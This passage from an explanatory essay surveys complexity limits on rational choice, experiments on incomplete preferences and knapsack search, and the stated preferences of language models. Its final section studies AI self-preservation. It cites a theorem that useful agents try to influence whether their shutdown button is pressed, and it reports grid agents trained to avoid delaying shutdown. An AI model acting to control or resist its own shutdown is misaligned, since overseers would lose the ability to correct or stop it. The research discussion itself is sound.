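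Without symmetry, something like the 2011 result should hold in Camara's setting too. Because a finite record covers only finitely many decisions, an observer can fit a utility function that allows any interactions among those and treats all further decisions separately. The function's Hadwiger number then stops growing, so the record can't show that the agent violates the condition in the second theorem. For agents in general, the three-way conflict is therefore a claim about what a choice procedure would do as menus grow, and a record of past choices can't establish it.

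In 2021, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that the consumer's problem is NP-hard and that people may therefore turn to heuristics such as separate mental budgets for food and holidays. Their model treats the utility function as part of the input, so their proof shows only that no fast algorithm works for every possible consumer. A particular consumer's utility function might still make her problem easy. Camara's theorems fix the utility function and vary only the menu, so they apply to a single agent. They also support Gilboa and colleagues' explanation of mental budgets, because an agent that satisfies the axioms can choose tractably only if it divides a large problem into separate parts.

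### When lowering the standard does not help

For the objectives in Camara's conflict, an agent that settles for less than the best plan can still get at least half of that plan's value. Results from 2026 show that this isn't always possible.

Camara assumes that each menu describes its payments plainly. But information can also be hard to interpret, as when a holding company tells an investor only that profits will be high if a certain delivery problem has a short enough route. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies agents who receive information like this. The states, actions and utilities are few and fixed. The agent receives a report and knows the program that generated it from the true state and some random numbers, but isn't told how likely the report was in each state.

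Suppose Ines gets such a report on whether the orchestra will keep its grant. As before, practising is worth 6 if it does and 2 if it doesn't, reading law is worth 2 and 6, and dividing her time is worth 3 either way. To choose exactly as expected utility requires, she has to know which plan is better given the report. Liu proves that no tractable rule can do this for every program and report unless one action is best in every state, or P = PP. (PP is a class at least as hard as NP. It includes the problem of telling whether more than half of a circuit's possible inputs make it answer "yes".)

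Ines always gets 3 if she ignores the report and divides her time. This guarantees her at least half of what the best action would yield, which is never more than 6. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee a larger fraction after every report. If she tosses a coin to choose between practising and reading law, she averages 4 in each state and guarantees two-thirds. Under a slightly stronger conjecture, no tractable randomised rule can guarantee more. Under these assumptions, a fast agent who studies the report therefore can't guarantee a larger fraction than one who ignores it, even when the program can produce only two different reports.

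Ines's problem is easier if she only needs to do well on average over the reports she might get and accepts a small chance of failure. She can run the program many times for each state, count how often it produces the report she received, and use those frequencies to estimate the report's probability in each state. Liu shows that this gets her as close as she likes to the best average payoff in polynomial time, if the number of possible reports is at most polynomial. If the number is exponential, she again can't be sure of beating what she would get with no information, assuming a conjecture on which some cryptography also depends.

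*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lowers the standard much further, in games with many players. It requires only that no player's action be strictly worse than all that player's alternatives, given what the others do. Deciding whether a game has such an outcome is NP-complete, as it is for a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player's action is a best reply to the others. The problem becomes tractable if some players may fall short of the standard. When each player has ten actions, a randomised algorithm can quickly find an outcome in which 90% of players avoid their worst action, or one in which 10% play their best. Choosing every action at random achieves these fractions on average, and guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard.

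A single agent can avoid its worst action by comparing its options. Games are harder because other players' moves can turn a good action into the worst one. The greedy rule doesn't face this problem because its guarantee assumes an objective that never falls when a payment rises, so no later contract can reduce what Ines has already gained.

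## How people and language models choose when comparisons are missing or hard

Camara's theorems describe what any fast agent can and can't do. Experiments are needed to find out whether people have gaps in their preferences, and what they give up when a problem is too hard to solve exactly. Gaps are hard to observe because a single choice from each menu seldom reveals them.

### Paying to put off a choice

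One remedy is to let people decline for a small fee. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, did this with five headsets that cost about the same but had different merits. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Each participant saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Afterwards each person made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four won the headset they had picked. In the first and second experiments respectively, winners paid £1 and 50p if they had deferred at that menu, or £4 and £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

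The fee helps to separate gaps in preferences from ties. Someone who is indifferent between two headsets can take either and has no reason to pay for a delay. But a person with a complete ranking might pay for information, or for time to work out their ranking. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before the final choice, so some of those who deferred may have been waiting to do that. The second experiment didn't let them try the headsets on, and people deferred about as often. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't prove a gap.

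About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred at nearly half of their menus. One of them chose headset *v* over *w* and *y*, and *z* over *w* and *y*, but deferred whenever *v* and *z* were both on offer. We would expect this from someone who ranks *v* and *z* above the others but can't compare *v* with *z*.

The table pools the two experiments. "Consistent" means that a person's choices contained no reversals or cycles, leaving deferrals aside.

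| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 128 | 154 |
| Consistent | 57% | 71% |
| Consistent, minus the share of random choosers who would pass | 57% | 61% |
| Consistent, among the most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Consistent, among the least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

The difference between 57% and 71% is weaker evidence than it seems that forcing a choice makes people less consistent, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The figures in the third row are adjusted for this using simulated people who choose at random from the same menus, and the adjustment cuts the difference from 14 percentage points to 4. A separate experiment with lotteries found no overall difference between the groups.

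The last two rows divide people by how hard they said they find decisions, on a questionnaire. Everyone in the forced group faced the same 26 menus, so the number of choices can't explain why the indecisive were less consistent (47% against 70%). This comparison is more convincing than the headline figure, and it fits the idea that some inconsistency comes from having to choose without a settled preference.

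Forced choosers also became more consistent as they went on. The odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they received no new information. They may have been forming preferences as they chose. If so, the gaps in their preferences were closing without anyone exploiting them, through a different mechanism from the contracts that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also compared two models of the people who deferred. In the first, a person has a complete ordering. In the second, she has a partial ordering, chooses when one option is at least as good as all the rest, and defers otherwise. The second model fitted 81% of these people better, but it had an advantage, since every deferral counts as a mistake under the first. It fitted 30% of them perfectly, which is less likely to happen by chance.

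### Randomising and reversing

Experimenters can also let people leave a choice to chance. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), whose results Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarise, gave people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same two sums of money. Each time, participants could pick one or let a random device decide. Half of them used the device more than once.

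A person who has a complete ranking and prefers better odds could be indifferent between the bet and one of the lotteries, but not between the bet and two lotteries with different odds. Repeated use of the device is therefore evidence against a simple tie, by the same reasoning as in the small-improvement test. It also has the same weakness, because someone who doesn't notice small differences in odds might use the device twice in a row.

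Another explanation is that some people like randomising. In a follow-up, about a third of the repeated users were always willing to pay a little for the device, and half never were. Cettolin and Riedl interpret the first group as having a taste for randomising and the second as having gaps in their preferences, as in Bewley's model, where an agent can't settle on one probability.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles and let them directly report gaps in their preferences. They paid people based on preferences estimated from the rankings. About 40% of people reported gaps, though not often. Gaps were about as common when the probabilities were known, which suggests that they came more from tastes than from beliefs. Forcing people to choose produced more inconsistencies and preference reversals.

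Some psychologists infer gaps in people's preferences from answers that change with how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a study of two plans for a polluted beach. One plan would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost at which the two plans would be equally good. Their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

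Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as real only if it stays the same under irrelevant changes in how someone asks about it, and by that definition many preferences are missing. The definition is reasonable for an adviser who wants to know what a client values. But people's choices would also reverse if they had two complete orderings and the question determined which one they used. Reversals are therefore weaker evidence of missing preferences than a person's refusal to answer.

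### Packing a knapsack

People who know what they want may still fail to find it. Experimenters can study this separately from gaps in preferences by telling participants what to maximize. Many use the knapsack problem, which is usually stated as choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

Suppose Ines has 10 hours to negotiate her contract with the firm.

| Clause | Worth to Ines | Hours needed | Worth per hour |
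|---|---|---|---|
| Pension | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Car | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Bonus | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Extra holiday | 20 | 4 | 5 |

A greedy method repeatedly takes the clause worth most per hour among those that still fit. It takes the pension, which leaves no room for the car or the bonus, and then adds the holiday, for a total of 80. The car and the bonus together are worth 90. Ines would find them if she chose the car first and then continued greedily. The number of items that someone must choose first for the greedy method to find the best set is called Sahni-*k*, and here it is 1. Higher values mean more combinations to try and more to remember.

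In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total value and weight of the items selected so far, and people earned more the closer they came to the best value. They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but on average they reached 97.4% of the best value, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random.

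So whether their performance looks poor or excellent depends on the standard. This fits the earlier point that near-optimal answers to the knapsack problem are much easier to find than optimal ones, and it shows that a person may lose little by failing to optimise.

The success rate ranged from about 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. It fell as the number of items rose and as Sahni-*k* rose. An earlier study of 124 people also found that success fell as Sahni-*k* rose. People typically began with items worth a lot for their weight, then tried swaps. They rarely removed items they had put in early, even when those items were wrong. A common computer method, which fills in a large table of partial solutions, didn't predict which problems people found hard. Its table for the first problem would need about 109 bits, well beyond human working memory.

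People who found the best set also did not always recognise it as the best. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31% missed it on their second. Checking that a set reaches a given value is easy, but checking that no better set exists may require another long search.

Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that people's preferences are "effectively incomplete" when the best option is too hard to find. This conflates lacking a preference with being unable to find the preferred option. The participants could easily rank any two sets by the values displayed on the screen, so their ordering was complete even though the search for the best set was intractable.

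A better argument about incompleteness applies when nobody supplies the values. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019) point out that ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and say that ranking these could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons. That figure is wrong because it is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. The 1,024 bundles form only 523,776 pairs, and an ordinary sorting method needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons. Their broader point still holds, since the number of bundles doubles with each additional good and a supermarket may stock 40,000 goods. A shopper could have a complete ordering of so many bundles only by using a rule to compare them.

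### Whether people set their effort in advance

The knapsack experiments give little support to the many models of optimal effort in which a person estimates how hard a problem is and then decides how much work to put into it. In Murawski and Bossaerts's study, the average gain from further search soon fell to zero, yet most of people's search time came after that point. They also got closer to the best value on the problems they solved least often.

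That second result depends on only eight problems. Hard problems might have many sets that are almost as good as the best one, so a high score needn't mean more effort. The continued search is a bigger problem for the theory. If thinking longer took any time or effort that people wanted to save, those with accurate expectations should have stopped. They might have overestimated their chance of improving, which is understandable when they couldn't tell whether they already had the best set.

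Later experiments used yes-or-no versions of the problem, such as whether any set within the weight limit is worth at least a given amount. In Ines's case, a target of 50 is obviously possible and 160 obviously isn't, but the answer for 85 has to be worked out. Computers also tend to take longest on randomly generated problems near the point where about half of them have the answer "yes".

*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) compared this pattern across three tasks. People decided whether a short enough route connected 20 cities, solved a logic puzzle with switches and light bulbs, and worked on a knapsack problem with six items. They were less accurate near the halfway point in all three. In the two tasks where they could stop early, they also spent longer there, by about 5 of the 40 seconds allowed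 on the routes and 16 of the 110 allowed on the puzzle.

This could happen without any forecast, even though it looks like sensible budgeting of effort. If Ines works until she finds a set that reaches the target or loses patience, hard problems will take her longer even if they look the same as easy ones at the start.

Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, used brain scans to look for signs that people estimate a problem's difficulty early on. Twenty people each tried 56 knapsack problems, with 22 seconds for each problem, and answered 78% correctly. The researchers expected brain activity to reflect difficulty from the start, because people could roughly estimate difficulty by quickly comparing the target with the total value of the items. They found no significant relationship between brain activity and difficulty in the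 first 5.5 seconds, but they found several later. With only 20 participants, they could easily have missed a weak early signal.

Another limitation of these studies is that problems near the halfway point are both hard to compute and hard to guess. On the other problems, someone who noticed only that the target was very low or very high would usually be right without solving the problem. Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025), in *A robust measure of complexity*, define one task as more complex than another if people are less likely to get it right whatever the reward, and show that this complexity depends on initial uncertainty as well as difficulty. The lower accuracy near the halfway point may therefore reflect both.

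*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, January 2026) reviews two decades of such work and concludes that people do not appear to allocate mental effort in advance when they face a hard choice. According to the review, they neither treat the uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it. Theories of computational difficulty predict their effort and performance better.

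If that is right, it is evidence against models in which people budget their effort for each problem before starting, and weaker evidence against models in which they decide as they go. It doesn't undermine bounded optimality as a standard, because the best program for a given machine might not forecast difficulty at all if forecasting took time and rarely helped.

However, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people do account for mental costs when they form strategies. A cost that rises more than in proportion to a strategy's complexity fitted their data best. The two findings are compatible if people learn what a familiar kind of task demands but can't foresee how hard a particular problem will be. But a modeller still needs to know how costly effort is, and Otto (2026) reports that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed account of where those costs come from. Until it has one, the earlier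 objection about adjustable costs in resource-rational analysis applies to these models too.

### Treating decisions one at a time

People can also make a hard problem easier by ignoring the connections between its parts. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to consider two decisions together before answering either. The first was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose A and D, even though the combined results of that pair are worse than those of B and C.

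| Pair | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two rows of this table as a single choice, everyone chose the second row. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money. Ellis and Freeman report that 28% of the participants in the repeated experiment chose A and D, and 11% chose B and C. Using a statistical model of answers to an unpaid survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of people treated the decisions separately.

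In this design, choosing A and D shows that someone isn't considering the total, but not that they are treating the decisions separately. Ellis and Freeman therefore let people choose from a range of combinations in each part of a decision, and repeated the same part while changing the other parts. Someone who treats each part separately should make the same choice in the repeated part every time, while someone who considers the whole should care only about the total. In one of their three experiments, participants shopped for fictitious goods and earned money according to a fixed formula, so differences in taste couldn't affect the result.

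At most 15% of people made choices that fitted treating the parts jointly. Far more made choices that fitted treating them separately, and between 45% and 57% fitted neither pattern exactly. After allowing for how easily each pattern could arise by chance, Ellis and Freeman classified 73% of people as treating the parts separately, 14% as treating them jointly, and 5% as doing something in between.

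This agrees with Camara's prediction that a fast, symmetric agent who satisfies the expected-utility axioms will make each decision separately. But it is weak evidence for Camara's explanation, because the theorems apply as the number of decisions grows, and adding up two small gambles is easy. People may carry over a habit that serves them in larger problems, or may not realise that considering the decisions together would pay more. Ellis and Freeman didn't try to distinguish such explanations. An experiment that varied the number of connected decisions would be more informative.

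Tversky and Kahneman's participants also depart from the prediction in one respect. An agent who satisfied the axioms and cared only about total money would rank the two combined gambles the same way in both versions of the question. Most participants chose the worse combination when it came in parts, but none did when they saw it whole. They behaved more like Ines, who follows her greedy rule but would abandon it if someone offered her just two complete plans.

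### Stated preferences in language models

If capable artificial agents tend to acquire complete preference orderings, more capable language models should give more coherent answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs of described outcomes, then fitted a utility function with random noise to the answers. Larger models answered more decisively and with fewer preference cycles, and a single utility function predicted their answers better.

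The result favours the prediction, but a question that accepts only "A" or "B" can't record a missing comparison. Suppose a model picks A half the time. It may be indifferent, or unable to compare the two, or it may always name whichever option comes first while the researcher alternates the order. A model that can't compare them but always picks the same one will appear to have a firm preference.

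The small-improvement test would also help distinguish a missing comparison from a tie. Suppose a model picks A over B half the time, and picks an improved version of A over the original 95% of the time. If every utility is equally noisy, a single utility function predicts that the model will also pick the improved version over B 95% of the time. If the model still picked the improved version over B only about 50% of the time, a missing comparison would be a better explanation than a tie.

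Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed with the format of the question. Answers that change in this way don't express preferences under Cailloux and Destercke's definition.

If larger models do have more complete preferences, the cause may be something other than avoiding losses. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that this method forces people to choose even when they find the answers incomparable. They prove that a person forced to choose in this way will appear irrational in the data the system learns from, since she may choose differently another time. A system trained this way might learn to give definite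 answers because its training data include no examples of people declining to choose.

Thornley's proposal requires the opposite result, an agent designed to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, while still preferring to do its task well in either case. Benavoli and colleagues summarise the theorem behind this proposal: an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed, or prefer that it not be, and will then try to influence whether it is pressed. Their own solution keeps the ordering complete but gives up continuity, by ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task.

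In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained small neural networks to behave in this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could delay their own shutdown by pressing a button. An agent's reward depended on the share it collected of the coins available in a run of that length, and shrank if the agent kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins efficiently whichever length they chose.

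Because the reward depended on the share of a run's available coins that the agent collected, adding coins to the longer run would give it no reason to choose that run more often. Its choices therefore suggest a gap in its preferences more than a tie. But the training also rewarded variety for its own sake, so such an agent might be closer to the people in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment who paid for the random device than to those who used it only when it was free. The difference matters for shutdown, because an agent that values variety might be willing to give something up for some control over when it stops.
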